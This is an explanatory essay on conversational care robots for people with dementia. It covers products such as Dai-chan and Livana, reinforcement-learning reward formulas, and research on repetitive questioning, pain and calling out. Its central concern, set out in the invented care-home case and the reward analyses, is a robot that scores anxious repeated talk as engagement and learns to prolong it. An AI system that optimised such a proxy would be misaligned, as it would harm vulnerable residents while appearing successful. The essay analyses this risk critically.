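# When care robots mistake distressed or repetitive talk for engagement in people with dementia

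## Care robots that learn from conversation with people with dementia

Care robots, which researchers call socially assistive robots, provide conversation and company but don't lift, wash or feed people. Companies and universities build many of them for people with dementia, because care staff and relatives rarely have enough time for conversation. Some of these robots adjust what they say to the person's response, which designers can measure most easily by whether the person answers and for how long. Speech then serves as a proxy for something harder to measure, such as wellbeing. The proxy fails when someone talks a lot because she is frightened, in pain or unable to remember the answer to a question she has asked.

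In an invented case, a woman of 84 sits in the lounge of a care home with a robot on the table in front of her. She asks it when her daughter is coming. The robot answers "at four" and asks what her daughter does for a living. She tells it, looks at the door, and a few minutes later asks again when her daughter is coming. She asks this eleven times in an hour, and by the end her voice has risen and she is pulling at her sleeve. The robot has a microphone and a timer. Its software logs 31 minutes of her speech and ranks the session as the best of the week.

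No known study documents a deployed robot that has learned to prolong a person's distress. However, several of the components that could lead to this behavior exist separately in products and published research, and the concern is what could happen if they were combined.

### What dementia changes in a conversation

Dementia is a lasting decline in memory, thinking and everyday abilities. Several brain diseases cause it, most often Alzheimer's. New memories may not form, so a person can understand an answer and forget it five minutes later, yet still feel the worry that made them ask. People with dementia also lose concentration quickly, and a television in the room may be enough to make them lose track of a conversation. They have trouble finding names and other nouns, and someone with a sore hip may complain about the chair or simply call out. Designers therefore cannot count on the person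 to tell a robot that something is wrong, or to end an upsetting conversation.

### Conversational robots in 2026

Dai-chan is a boy-shaped robot about 30 centimetres tall that chats and sings. The Harmony, a company that runs care homes in Fukuoka prefecture in southern Japan, developed it after trying an off-the-shelf talking robot. Standard AI could not keep up a meaningful conversation with residents who had dementia, and background noise disrupted the speech recognition. According to tech360.tv's *Japanese Nursing Home Utilises AI-Powered Robot To Alleviate Anxiety In Dementia Patients* (2023), Dai-chan has no fixed script, and its AI uses how engaged the resident appears to decide whether to ask follow-up questions or change the subject. Kazuya Takahashi, the chief executive, said the robot had reduced the number of people showing symptoms such as agitation, but gave no figures.

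The robot is still on sale. The Harmony (ザ・ハーモニー) has sold more than 200 since April 2023, at 298,200 yen each before tax, according to the company's entry in a Japanese equipment-lending scheme, *認知症コミュニケーションロボット「だいちゃん」*. The company's intended users include people who develop behavioural symptoms unless a carer is constantly with them. Care homes are therefore likely to use the robot with some of the residents whose talk is hardest to interpret.

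The Harmony is also moving Dai-chan to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and this has made the robot's replies slower. The Kyushu bureau of Japan's economy ministry (METI Kyushu) describes the work in *ザ・ハーモニー株式会社(介護事業)の取組み事例*. Five trainees analysed recordings of real conversations and interviews about satisfaction, then split up to work on a "listening mode" and a "conversation mode". They came up with a feature that immediately plays a short murmur of acknowledgement, chosen to suit the speaker's emotion, while the language model prepares its answer. The trainees wanted to make the pause feel shorter, not to detect distress, but the robot must already make some guess about how the speaker feels to choose a murmur.

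Tomori, another Japanese robot, is used in private homes. It reminds people to take their medicine, passes on messages from relatives, makes small talk and answers repeated questions. Its developers based its phrasing on the techniques of human helpers. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, which backed the project, describes it in *認知症向け仮想ヘルパーと自立支援プラットフォームの創出*. The developers ran Tomori in 14 households and found that in some cases the person acted more readily on the robot's prompt than on a relative's. Relatives most wanted relief from the strain of wandering and anger, which the developers consider an unsolved problem.

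A robot can answer a repeated question as evenly the eleventh time as the first. MIT Technology Review's *How cuddly robots could change dementia care* describes this as an advantage, and relatives who have answered the same question all afternoon will understand why. But the robot also never shows the weariness that might lead a human listener to wonder why the person keeps asking.

The closest real example to the invented case comes from France. Livana is a conversational AI that speaks in a personalised voice and draws on a life history supplied by the family. Blick's *En France, l'IA se met au service des malades d'Alzheimer* (2026) describes an 83-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease talking on the phone with Livana, which speaks in what sounds like her grandson's voice. She says that she has paid her taxes and that neither of them owes anything more, which she repeats very often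 during the day. After about ten minutes she tires of the conversation and hands the phone back. She seems proud of having paid the taxes, and nothing in the scene suggests distress. But a timer would record ten minutes of talk and would not show that she often repeats one of her sentences. Seven of the 29 people with Alzheimer's disease in the home are trying the system, which staff use partly to calm severe agitation and partly to keep a resident company when they are short-staffed. It is too early to conclude that Livana reduces agitation, according to Infobae's *Francia prueba robots e IA para acompañar a personas con alzhéimer* (2026).

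The Japanese manufacturer TPR also sells a care-home robot that keeps session logs. The robot, CoRoMoCo, uses generative AI to talk with residents and offers company to those who feel lonely at night. According to TPR's *生成AIによる会話と感情推定でコミュニケーションをサポートするロボット*, staff can open a web page showing conversation transcripts, heart rate, a smile score and the software's estimate of the resident's emotions. This gives staff much more than a count of minutes, but TPR warns customers not to base medical judgements on the sensor data.

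### How a robot learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its choices by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) surveys its use in physical robots that interact with people.

Suppose a resident has just mentioned her garden and stopped speaking. The *state* is what the software registers about that moment. The robot can take one of three *actions*: ask a follow-up question about the garden, change the subject, or stay quiet. Twenty seconds later, the software computes the *reward*, a single number that the robot's program is designed to maximize over time. The designers decide what the number measures, which in this example is the share of those twenty seconds that the resident spends speaking. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action based on the state. In its simplest form, it is a table with an estimated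 value for each action and an instruction to pick the highest.

All three estimates start at 0.5. The robot asks about the garden and the resident talks for 14 of the 20 seconds, so the reward is 0.7. Now comes the *update*, which moves the old estimate part of the way towards the result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The learning rate α sets how far each reward moves the estimate. With α at 0.2, the estimate for the follow-up question rises to 0.54. On other occasions the robot changes the subject and receives a reward of 0.2, which lowers the estimate for that action to 0.44, or stays quiet and receives 0.1, which lowers the estimate for silence to 0.42. The follow-up question now has the highest estimate. The robot will still try the other actions now and then, because it cannot find a better one without experimenting. One common method is to choose at random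 a small fraction of the time. If that fraction is a tenth, the robot asks the follow-up question in about 93 per cent of such moments.

A conversation has more than one turn, and the aim is to collect the most reward over all of them. A widely used rule called Q-learning therefore adds a term for the future:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action *a* in state *s*, and *r* is the reward. Max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the next state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. If the question about the garden leads to a state in which the resident is telling a story, and the best action there has a value of 0.8, then with γ at 0.9 the estimate for the question rises from 0.5 to 0.684, compared with 0.54 under the simpler rule. The robot's policy therefore comes to favour actions that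 lead to talkative situations later, as well as actions that get an answer now.

The topic of conversation does not enter this calculation, so 14 seconds of anxiously asking "When is my daughter coming?" would produce the same 0.54 as the talk about the garden. As Akalin and Loutfi explain, designers specify the goal and the algorithm works out how to reach it, so the choice of reward matters a great deal. Some of the robots in their survey get their reward from engagement, comfort or attention. Akalin and Loutfi also count a robot's ability to learn a separate policy for each person as an advantage. In many settings it is, but with someone who asks one question all day, the robot would fit its policy to that question.

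The word "reinforcement" has another meaning in psychology, where it refers to an increase in a person's behaviour because of what follows it. For example, a resident calls out, somebody comes, and she then calls out more often. This can happen without any algorithm. With a robot in the room, both kinds of reinforcement could occur at once, since the resident's speech may raise the robot's reward while the robot's reply gives her a reason to speak again. A researcher could detect a change in the robot's policy from software logs, but would have to observe the resident over time to establish that she now calls out more.

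### Which robots learn while in use

Many care robots do not learn from reward during use, and some follow a script. *Older Adults’ Engagement and Mood During Robot-Assisted Group Activities in Nursing Homes* (Tanner, Urech and colleagues, 2023) reports on NAO, a small humanoid robot. After a technician started the software, NAO led nursing home residents in Switzerland through ready-made programmes of gymnastics, singing and storytelling.

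Others run on a prompted language model, which produces each reply from developers' written instructions and the conversation so far. Tomori is one example. Others are the Hyodol dolls, which Jewish World Review describes as plush toys that communicate through ChatGPT; South Korean welfare programmes have given 14,000 of them to older people. Researchers at Indiana University have adapted a robot called QT to ask AI-generated questions that keep people with dementia talking, MIT Technology Review reported. AI companies use reinforcement learning to train such models, but the models do not normally keep learning once the robot is in a resident's room. The robot can still try to keep a resident talking all afternoon if it is instructed to, but it won't get better at this by itself.

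Paro, the robotic seal found in many dementia units, may be an exception. Its manufacturer says it remembers which behaviours led its owner to give it attention, and develops a character of its own. That would be learning from attention during use, though Paro does not hold conversations. Dai-chan is harder to classify. It responds to apparent interest, but it could do this by following a written rule ("if the resident seems interested, ask another question"), and public descriptions of the robot do not mention a reward or an update.

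Robots rarely learn during live conversation because it takes too many exchanges. The garden example took three exchanges to fill in three numbers for one state, and a useful policy has a great many states. Akalin and Loutfi point out that long training with a live person causes fatigue and loss of interest, and that most researchers train and test their systems in simulation. A simulated resident shows distress only if someone has programmed it to.

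Reporters and developers have observed people with dementia repeating themselves to conversational machines, and researchers have built robots that use engagement as their reward. If the reward counts only speech, such a robot would score anxious talk as success. The further claim that it would learn to prolong the anxiety is an inference, and it also assumes that some of the robot's actions keep the person anxious and talking.

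Developers can introduce the same error without a learning algorithm, though more slowly. They review recordings and revise their robots, as the trainees did with Dai-chan. If they mistook long conversations for good ones, they would make the same changes by hand that the update rule makes automatically. The Dai-chan team also had interviews about satisfaction, which offers some protection.

Published worries about AI companions have mostly concerned problems other than misread engagement. The New York Times' *Could dementia patients benefit from an AI companion?* (2025) raised concerns about invented facts, disturbing turns in conversation, leaks of private information and the loss of human company. By contrast, a column in the Taipei Times (2026) discussed whether optimizing chatbots for engagement, a concern with young users, might help lonely older people. It might, if the chatbot does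 not mistake distressed or repetitive talk for engagement.

### What engagement means

In dementia research, "engagement" has a fairly definite meaning. Perugia and colleagues, quoted by Tanner and colleagues, define it as "the psychological state of well-being, enjoyment, and active involvement" that meaningful activities bring about. An engaged person is absorbed in the activity, has more energy and is in a better mood. Talking is not central to engagement. By this definition, the woman in the invented case is not engaged, however long she speaks, because engagement includes enjoyment.

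Observers using Jiska Cohen-Mansfield's Observational Measurement of Engagement, a standard instrument in the field, separately rate how long a person stays with an activity (duration), how closely they attend to it (attention), and whether they respond to it well or badly (attitude). The separate ratings can show that someone stayed with an activity for a long time but disliked it. A speech timer measures only duration at best, and does so poorly, since a person can stay with an activity for half an hour without speaking.

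Tanner and colleagues built their own scale for the Swiss sessions, and it did not score speech separately. Two raters watched video clips of 85 residents in four homes and scored each group from 1 to 5 on gaze, posture and activity. Listening to the robot's story counted as activity, as singing did, so a silent, attentive group could get full marks. A robot that measured engagement by speech would have underestimated that group's engagement, scoring it near zero.

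The researchers rated mood separately from engagement, partly because residents might join in out of politeness without enjoying themselves. Engagement averaged 4.19 and visible positive feeling 3.22, with almost no negative feeling. The scores describe whole groups, and the researchers did not record who had dementia, so they are weak evidence about any one resident. Even in these cheerful sessions, engagement scored about a point higher than positive feeling, a difference that a robot measuring only engagement would have missed.

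## Why people with dementia repeat questions, call out and talk anxiously

Researchers distinguish several kinds of repetitive and distressed talk, and one person may show more than one in an afternoon. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of talk | Example | Is the person distressed? |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive questioning: asking the same question again after someone has answered it | "What time is lunch?" | Sometimes. The person may be worried or hungry, or may simply have forgotten the answer. |
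| Repeated story: telling the same listener the same anecdote again | "I drove the number 12 bus for thirty years, you know." | Often not. Many people enjoy it. |
| Perseveration: repeating a word, phrase or idea after whatever prompted it has passed, without being able to shift away from it | "Tuesday", in answer to a question about the day and then to a question about tea | Often not, unless the person notices and minds. |
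| Calling out or screaming | "Help! Help me!" | Usually, though carers sometimes find no cause. |
| Anxious talk: dwelling aloud on fears, health or things that might go wrong | "I have to get home, they'll be locked out, what if they're locked out?" | Yes. |

Repeated stories are especially hard for a listener to judge. *I forgot she used to make chocolate cake* describes sessions in which people with dementia told stories from their lives, with relatives helping when they got stuck. They found this a positive experience, and retold stories over the following days. A man called Bruce said he was very proud to have played in a grand final. But the sessions brought tears too, along with sadness about people they missed and anger about what dementia had taken from them. A listener might therefore interrupt Bruce because they take all repetition as a warning sign, or miss the anger because they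 assume old stories are always pleasant. Like Bruce, the Frenchwoman who kept telling Livana about her taxes seemed proud of what she was repeating.

People can also hide how they feel about repeating themselves. In *Sometimes it feels like thinking in syrup*, which draws on interviews with people who developed dementia relatively young, one man says he gets annoyed when he notices himself doing it, and pretends he hasn't noticed.

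### How common repetition and calling out are

The largest set of figures on repetition comes from a website where users, most of them carers, choose which symptoms to track. Reeve, Molin and colleagues (2017), in *Exploration of verbal repetition in people with dementia*, analysed the site's records of 1,707 people with dementia. Users tracked verbal repetition in 807 of these people, making it the most popular of the 60 symptoms. Of the 807 people, just over 90 per cent repeated questions, most often about coming events or the time and date. About 60 per cent repeated stories or information, and 24 per cent showed perseveration or other repetition. Many people did more than one of these things.

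The median was 5 episodes a day, but the range ran from about one every two weeks to 624 a day, which would mean someone repeating herself every minute and a half throughout a 16-hour day.

None of this shows how common repetition is among people with dementia, because users picked the symptoms that mattered most to them. A man who told the same story every evening to a wife who didn't mind would probably not appear among the 807. The users had also sought out a dementia website, and they supplied the diagnoses and counts themselves. They tracked repetition in 57 per cent of people with mild dementia, but in only 36 per cent of those with moderate and 40 per cent of those with severe dementia. This may be because repetition becomes rarer as dementia progresses, or because carers start to worry more about other things. Prevalence estimates from earlier studies, which used different definitions,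 ranged from 31 to 90 per cent.

Researchers in nursing homes have mostly counted disruptive vocalisation, a broad term for screaming, moaning, cursing, constant requests and other sounds that disturb people nearby. The usual estimate is that 10 to 40 per cent of residents do this, but the evidence for it is weak. *Vocally disruptive behavior in the elderly* (von Gunten, Alnawaqil and colleagues, 2008) reviewed studies that defined the behaviour in different ways, the largest of which had 408 participants. *Effects of Nonpharmacological Interventions on Disruptive Vocalisation in Nursing Home Patients* (Ahmed, Obieta and colleagues, 2022) gives the same range and notes that the figures are about 20 years old. *Decibels Intervention* (Bourbonnais, Lalonde and Lavallée, 2018), a manual for carers, puts the share at up to 60 per cent.

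Reported rates of "vocal behaviour" depend heavily on which sounds researchers include. Ahmed and colleagues count singing and humming, which can be cheerful. In *The outcomes of a person-centered, non-pharmacological intervention in reducing agitation*, a study of rural Australian nursing homes, 61 per cent of residents with dementia repeated sentences and 23 per cent screamed, and either figure could be reported as the rate for the same homes.

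These sounds can also take up a lot of time. In one study that von Gunten and colleagues describe, 68 residents with severe cognitive impairment made disruptive sounds an average of 15 times an hour, for about 40 seconds each. A timer that counted these sounds as conversation would log about ten minutes of speech an hour.

### Memory, planning and worry

People with dementia often say that they repeat questions because they have forgotten the answers. Persson, Dahlberg and colleagues (2023), in *Daily time management in dementia*, interviewed six people with mild to moderate dementia and nine of their relatives. The people with dementia said they asked again because they had forgotten, had not understood or wanted to be sure they had something right. Some tried to hold back to spare their partners. Simple electronic calendars that showed the day and time reduced their questions about time,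 as one would expect if they asked because they lacked that information. But one man said he might ask his partner thirteen times if something was particularly troublesome, which suggests that worry also played a part.

Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because trouble forming new memories is the hallmark of Alzheimer's disease, but not everyone with Alzheimer's repeats questions. Reeve and colleagues also cite a brain-scan study in which people who repeated questions more had greater blood flow around the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. People with severe memory problems tend to have less blood flow there, so the most forgetful people were probably not the ones who repeated questions most.

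Repeated stories may have more to do with executive function, the abilities people use to plan, switch attention and hold back a response. A person with poor executive function may be unable to leave a topic once she starts it. Reeve and colleagues report that, among the 54 people studied in *Repetitive behaviour in Alzheimer's disease* (Cullen, Coen and colleagues, 2005), those with worse executive function repeated more stories and statements, but not more questions. Perseveration also fits this explanation. It can appear early in Alzheimer's disease, and researchers have found no significant link between it and general measures of memory.

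Executive problems could still explain some repeated questions. A woman who cannot work out how one event leads to the next may keep asking about a hospital appointment because she cannot picture how she will get there. In Reeve and colleagues' data, trouble operating gadgets and appliances was the symptom most strongly associated with repetition. The odds that a user tracked this trouble were 3.65 times as high if the user also tracked repetition. Lack of initiative, lost objects and poor concentration had the next strongest associations. The researchers found nothing more specific than executive function that linked these symptoms, and they acknowledge that the pattern may partly reflect the carers who chose the symptoms.

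Anxiety could produce the same questions. Reeve and colleagues see some support for this because people most often asked about coming events, but they add that difficulty with sequences would explain it equally well. SymptomGuide's *Repetitive questioning*, a handout for families, states more definitely that a repeated question is more often a request for reassurance than for information. This is sensible advice, but the website data cannot confirm it, because a record of the questions people repeated does not show how they felt when asking them.

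People with dementia can repeat questions for very different reasons, as two cases in *The Understanding and Experiences of Living with Dementia in Chinese New Zealanders* show. Wei, who has mild dementia and still works in a factory, knows that he repeats questions and does so to avoid making mistakes at work. John's mother asks his children how old they are 20 to 30 times during a dinner. She may be forgetting the answer, and she may also be enjoying her grandchildren's company each time she asks.

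Some evidence links calling out with low mood. Von Gunten and colleagues describe one comparison in which vocally disruptive residents scored higher than other residents on three depression scales, even after the researchers adjusted for cognitive impairment, age and gender. It is unclear which came first. Other people may avoid a resident who shouts, and being alone may make her depressed.

### Pain

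The evidence for pain is stronger because it comes from a randomised trial. *The response of agitated behavior to pain management in persons with dementia* (2014) reports on 352 patients with moderate to severe dementia and significant behavioural problems in 18 Norwegian nursing homes. Some units gave every patient daily pain treatment (paracetamol, morphine, a buprenorphine patch or pregabalin) for eight weeks, while the others continued their usual care. The treatment reduced aggression and restless movement, but its clearest effect was on verbal agitation. Treated patients complained less, asked for attention less often, and repeated fewer sentences and questions.

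Pain can therefore lead people to repeat questions that have nothing to do with pain. A resident whose hip hurts may keep asking what time lunch is, and ask less often after taking paracetamol. However, the trial does not show that pain causes most repeated questions, and some of the drugs can make people drowsy, which might also make them quieter.

Observational studies are consistent with the trial but harder to interpret. In *Discomfort and agitation in older adults with dementia*, Pelletier and Landreville (2007) had nurses rate 49 residents. After the researchers accounted for sex, disability and the severity of dementia, discomfort explained 30 per cent of the variation in verbal agitation. But "negative vocalisation" is one of the nine signs on the discomfort scale they used, and the same nurse filled in both scales for each resident. A resident who moaned a lot could score high on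 both scales for that reason alone.

According to the *Study Protocol* for the Behaviour and Pain in Dementia Study, the behaviours clinicians associate with pain can also come from embarrassment, depression or other distress. Clinicians can also mistake pain for depression. The case report *Pain* describes Ms A, who began to scream soon after surgery, when she had received only brief pain relief. Doctors thought her depression was getting worse and raised the doses of her antidepressant and an antipsychotic. At another hospital, she consistently acknowledged that her back and left leg hurt, and staff put her on regular painkillers.

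### Unmet needs and surroundings

Pain is one of many needs that a person with dementia may be unable to put into words. Cohen-Mansfield's unmet needs model attributes agitation to such needs, including loneliness, boredom and discomfort. It predicts that pain and discomfort lead to verbal agitation, while boredom leads to pacing and other restless movement. The Norwegian trial fits the first prediction reasonably well.

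In a study of 59 people with dementia cited by von Gunten and colleagues, those with impaired language called out or made other disruptive sounds more often, although other researchers have not always found this. In another study, residents screamed more when staff left them alone in their rooms in the evening. In *The meanings of screams in older people living with dementia*, Bourbonnais and Ducharme (2010) studied seven residents who screamed, along with their relatives and professional carers, and concluded that each person's screams form a "unique language" that others can learn. This finding concerns what people who know a resident well can learn to understand. With only seven residents, all from one nursing home, the study does not establish that every scream has a meaning.

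The model's weakness is that it is hard to disprove, because carers who look for a need and find nothing can always suppose that they missed it. According to *Therapy strategies for repetitive vocalizations in dementia*, people sometimes call out for months without any recognisable cause, until they are physically exhausted. An older classification that von Gunten and colleagues summarise also includes noise-making that seemed persistent and purposeless. This was more common than noise that seemed intended to get a response, though an observer who sees no purpose may not know the person well enough. The responses of people nearby may also help keep the calling going.

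Surroundings can also contribute to agitation. According to the stress threshold model, people become agitated when the demands on them exceed what they can tolerate, and their tolerance falls as the day goes on. *Environmental Triggers of Specific Subtypes of Agitation in People With Dementia* (Davidoff, Van Kraaij and colleagues, 2025) reports a study on a Belgian psychiatric ward for people with dementia and severe behavioural problems. The researchers enrolled 37 patients for a week each and could analyse data from 29. Sensors on the ward measured light, sound and temperature. An app prompted nurses nine times a day to visit the patient and rate their agitation at that moment.

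The researchers then examined conditions on the ward between 33 and 12 minutes before each rating, leaving out the last 12 minutes so that a patient's own shouting would not count as a cause of the shouting. The odds of verbal agitation roughly doubled for each standard deviation of extra variation in the sound level. Motor agitation, such as pacing, was more likely after dim light. It also became more common later in the day, as the stress threshold model predicts, but verbal agitation showed no clear pattern by time of day.

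These are early results. Only 34 of the 694 ratings recorded verbal agitation without motor agitation. The researchers chose the time window partly because it gave the strongest associations, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. A patient might also have been calling out for longer than 12 minutes, in which case some of the varying sound was her own voice. Davidoff and colleagues did not study robots, but their finding, if it holds up, would matter for care robots because a machine that talks and plays music in a lounge adds to the changes in sound.

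### How carers score verbal agitation

Much of this research relies on the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory (CMAI). A nurse or relative rates how often a person has shown each of 29 behaviours, usually over the past two weeks, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (several times an hour). The total can range from 29 to 203. In the French version that Pelletier and Landreville used, six of the items make up a separate score for verbal agitation:

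- complaining
- repetitious sentences or questions
- negativism
- constant requests for attention
- cursing or verbal aggression
- screaming

Every item on the CMAI carries the same weight. A man who asks about lunch several times an hour scores 7 for repetition, while a man who screams once or twice a week scores 3 for screaming. The scale doesn't record mood, so a carer could give a 7 to someone who cheerfully repeats the same sentence all day. Under the International Psychogeriatric Association's narrower definition, behaviour counts as agitation only if it is consistent with emotional distress, so a high CMAI score for repetition is not enough to show that someone is agitated in this sense.

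In *Care partner evaluation of the behaviors in the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory*, Oberdhan, Palsgrove and colleagues (2024) asked 30 Americans who looked after a spouse or parent with Alzheimer's disease for their views on the inventory's items. They recognised all the verbal behaviours. Repeated sentences and questions were the most frequent of the non-aggressive ones, but most care partners did not consider them severe. Two disagreed, and one of them called repetition the most draining part of caring. Strange noises, such as odd laughter or crying, were rarer and seemed more serious. Screaming was frequent and severe, and some feared it would lead to violence. Cursing troubled them partly because it might offend paid carers.

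Care partners welcomed any fall in how often a behaviour occurred, but Oberdhan and colleagues warn against inferring severity from frequency. The answers also mix the strain on other people with the person's own distress, which a listener needs to separate. A wife's question may exhaust her husband without distressing her, and a woman who moans quietly in her room may be in considerable pain but bother nobody.

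### The same words, different replies

In their manual, Bourbonnais and colleagues invent a resident called Mrs Gruda, who is 81 and screams "Help! Help! God, help me!" many times a day for different reasons. Sometimes she needs the toilet, and sometimes her arthritis hurts when staff lift her. She also screams when the corridor is noisy, when people leave her out of a conversation, and when her daughter goes home. A painkiller would help with the arthritis but not the noise, and holding her hand might help when she misses her daughter but not when she needs the toilet.

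Answering a repeated question truthfully can distress the person asking. The Alzheimer Society of Canada's *Repetitive behaviours* gives the example of Lily, who keeps asking why her mother hasn't visited. Her mother died many years ago. If someone tells her so, she hears it as if for the first time and grieves again. The charity recommends responding to the feeling behind the question, perhaps by looking at family photographs with her.

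The woman in the invented case who asked eleven times when her daughter was coming might need any of several replies. If she has only forgotten, "at four" is a good answer, and a note beside a clock might save her from asking again. If she is afraid that her daughter has had an accident, she needs reassurance, and a question about her daughter's job could prolong the worry. If her hip hurts, someone should check it. If she is looking forward to the visit, she may be delighted to talk about her daughter's job.

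*Are nurse's needs assessment methods robust enough to recognise palliative care needs* reports that some nurses become concerned when a person with dementia keeps calling out about pain or tiredness, while others see it as an attempt to get care. Bourbonnais and colleagues advise carers to look for the cause by trying different responses. A carer can ask Mrs Gruda whether she is in pain, take her to the toilet, turn off the television or offer a hot pad, and then see whether she stops screaming. A conversational robot can ask about pain, but it would have to fetch someone for most of the other responses.

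## How the amount of speech becomes a measure of success

A carer can judge whether a conversation is going well by watching the person's face, listening to her tone of voice and comparing today with yesterday, but a learning robot has only its reward. Designers could have people supply the reward directly. In experiments that Akalin and Loutfi survey, people did this by pressing buttons, or by stroking a robot when they liked what it did and tapping it when they didn't. But in one series of experiments with Sony's robot dog AIBO, the person stopped giving feedback after a while. Someone with dementia might also forget what the buttons were for.

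Speech avoids this problem because people produce it anyway, and a conversational robot already has to detect when a person starts and stops talking. Some researchers include the length of each answer in the robot's reward, while others use it afterwards to judge how well the robot performed.

### VITA, a coach rewarded for longer answers

The simplest published example is a workplace wellbeing coach, not a dementia robot. Spitale, Axelsson and Gunes (2023), in *VITA*, describe a child-like robot, 90 centimetres tall, that asks adults about a pleasant memory, say, or something they feel grateful for. After each answer the robot chooses one of three actions: it summarises what the person said, asks a follow-up question, or asks for another episode. ChatGPT then puts the chosen action into words. The reward is

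R = FV + SD

FV is facial valence, the software's estimate of how pleasant the person's expression is compared with their baseline. SD is speech duration, normalised in the same way, so it measures whether an answer was long or short for that person.

Spitale and colleagues included speech because of what they noticed when they recorded a human coach working with five researchers from their own laboratory. The coach decided where to take the conversation based on how much the person had shared. They use speech duration (SD) as a proxy for that amount. This is a sensible choice for a robot that asks people about their accomplishments, though the human coach could also hear what the answers were about, and SD measures only their length.

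Because the formula adds the two terms, a high value for one can make up for a low value for the other. If someone's expression is 1 point below her baseline and her answer is 2 points longer than usual, the reward is 1. The reward is also 1 if she looks 1 point happier than usual and gives an answer of ordinary length. VITA has a separate detector for awkward moments in the conversation, but the detector's output goes into the state, not the reward.

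Most robots do not learn during live conversation, but VITA did. It began with a policy trained on the recordings of the human coach, then adjusted a separate copy for each person. Seventeen employees of a technology company in Cambridge each had a session of about ten minutes once a week for four weeks. The average reward rose from −2.80 in the second week to −0.06 in the fourth. The researchers attribute the rise to longer speech and take it as evidence that the robot was adapting to each person. It may have been, but every employee had the learning version, so the study cannot show how much more they would have said anyway as they got used to talking to a robot. One employee described feeling awkward at first and then getting used to it.

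The employees also scored higher on four of six wellbeing scales after the four weeks. Longer answers accompanied better wellbeing in this group, but the study had no comparison group, so it is hard to know whether the robot caused either.

The researchers had screened the volunteers for anxiety and depression, and turned away 8 of 25 because their scores were above the mild range. This was to protect people who might find the sessions upsetting, but it also removed many of the volunteers most likely to talk at length out of worry. A long answer from one of the remaining 17 probably did mean that the person had something to share. A long answer from a care home resident with untreated pain is much weaker evidence of that.

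VITA's eight-turn sessions are a further protection, because the robot can draw out longer answers but cannot add turns to keep someone talking.

### Rewards designed for people with dementia

Fengpei Yuan, a robotics engineer, and colleagues have worked on the situation in the invented case, where a woman keeps asking when her daughter is coming. *A Simulated Experiment to Explore Robotic Dialogue Strategies for People with Dementia* (2021) concerns a robot that faces a repeated question. It can answer and leave it there, or answer and add a follow-up question, which may be easy or hard. The researchers used Q-learning to find out how often the robot should ask follow-up questions and how difficult they should be. The reward depends on what happens next:

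| Exchange | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot answers and asks nothing further | 0 |
| The person gives a relevant reply to the follow-up question | +1 to +3 |
| The person gives an irrelevant reply | +0.5 |
| The person says nothing | −0.2 × the difficulty of the question |

If the robot tells the woman "at four" and stops, it earns nothing. If it also asks what her daughter does for a living and she answers that her daughter is a nurse, it earns at least 1 point. If she instead looks at the door and asks "But is she coming?", her reply counts as irrelevant and the robot earns half a point. These scores don't depend on how she feels.

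It makes sense to give some credit for an irrelevant reply because, unlike silence, it shows that the person heard the question and tried to respond. The penalty for silence grows with the question's difficulty, which discourages questions that are too hard. But the half point for an irrelevant reply is enough to change which action scores higher. For a question of difficulty 2, the penalty for silence is 0.4. If the woman said something at least 45 per cent of the time, the robot would score higher on average by asking the question than by simply answering her, even if none of her replies were relevant.

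Yuan and colleagues ran the experiment entirely in simulation. They also describe earlier work by Magyar and colleagues (2019) on a learning robot for conversation with people with dementia. Yuan and colleagues describe the robot's states, its actions and the 20-minute conversations, but not its reward.

Yuan's group also built a simulated patient for reminiscence therapy, in which people talk about their past with the help of photographs and other prompts. The aim of that 2021 work was to get the person to talk as much as possible while keeping their state as positive as possible. This goes beyond counting speech, because a person might talk a lot and be unhappy.

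Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge*, used the same simulated patient and set out a reward in full. After each turn, the software classifies the patient's reply as absent, irrelevant or relevant, the patient's emotion as negative, neutral or positive, and the patient as confused or not confused. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible states. The robot can give an easy, moderate or difficult prompt, repeat itself, explain, or offer comfort. The reward for the turn is a sum:

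r = response + emotion + confusion + bonuses and penalties

| Part of the reward | Value |
|---|---|
| No reply | −2 |
| Irrelevant reply | +1.75 after a difficult prompt, +0.75 after a moderate one, +0.3 after any other action |
| Relevant reply | +3 after a difficult prompt, +2 after a moderate one, +0.75 after any other action |
| Emotion | −3 if negative, +1 if neutral, +2 if positive |
| Confusion | −2.5 if confused, +2 if not |
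| Session ends early | −200 |
| Patient gets through all the memory prompts, or the session reaches 50 rounds | +15 |

A smaller bonus rewards the robot for introducing a new memory prompt.

The emotion term can change the reward considerably. Suppose a patient who isn't confused gives a relevant reply to a difficult prompt. The robot earns 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 if she is happy, but 3 − 3 + 2 = 2 if she is upset. This reward therefore favors happy talk over unhappy talk, whereas one based only on speaking time would not distinguish between them.

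A happy, unconfused patient who says nothing earns the robot −2 + 2 + 2 = 2, the same as the upset patient who gives a relevant reply. If the silent patient is calm rather than happy, the score is only 1. Someone silently enjoying a photograph of her old street can therefore earn the robot a lower score than someone telling it, relevantly and in tears, about her husband's death. The formula applies the same ranking every time, whereas a therapist would judge each case and might sometimes prefer the tearful conversation, since reminiscence can bring up sadness that a person wants to talk about.

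The largest number in the table is the 200-point penalty for a session that ends early. The worst possible turn, with a silent, upset and confused patient, scores −7.5. Zhao and colleagues set γ, the weight on future rewards, at 0.95, so an endless series of such turns adds up to −7.5 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = −150. An early end therefore scores worse than any number of these turns. The penalty is the same when the patient is tired and stopping would be kind. There is a case for a heavy penalty, because a therapy session that stops after two minutes does little good, and penalizing early ends also discourages the robot from upsetting the patient.

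In the simulation, the robot behaved better than these extremes might suggest. The policy that Zhao and colleagues later gave to GPT-5, OpenAI's language model, offers comfort whenever the patient seems upset but not confused, even if she is replying relevantly, and explains or repeats things when she is confused. A fixed rule also makes the robot offer her a choice when negative emotion or confusion persists, whatever the reward would favour. Two dementia nurse practitioners examined the cause-and-effect pattern the researchers had extracted from the simulation and judged it consistent with what they knew of dementia care.

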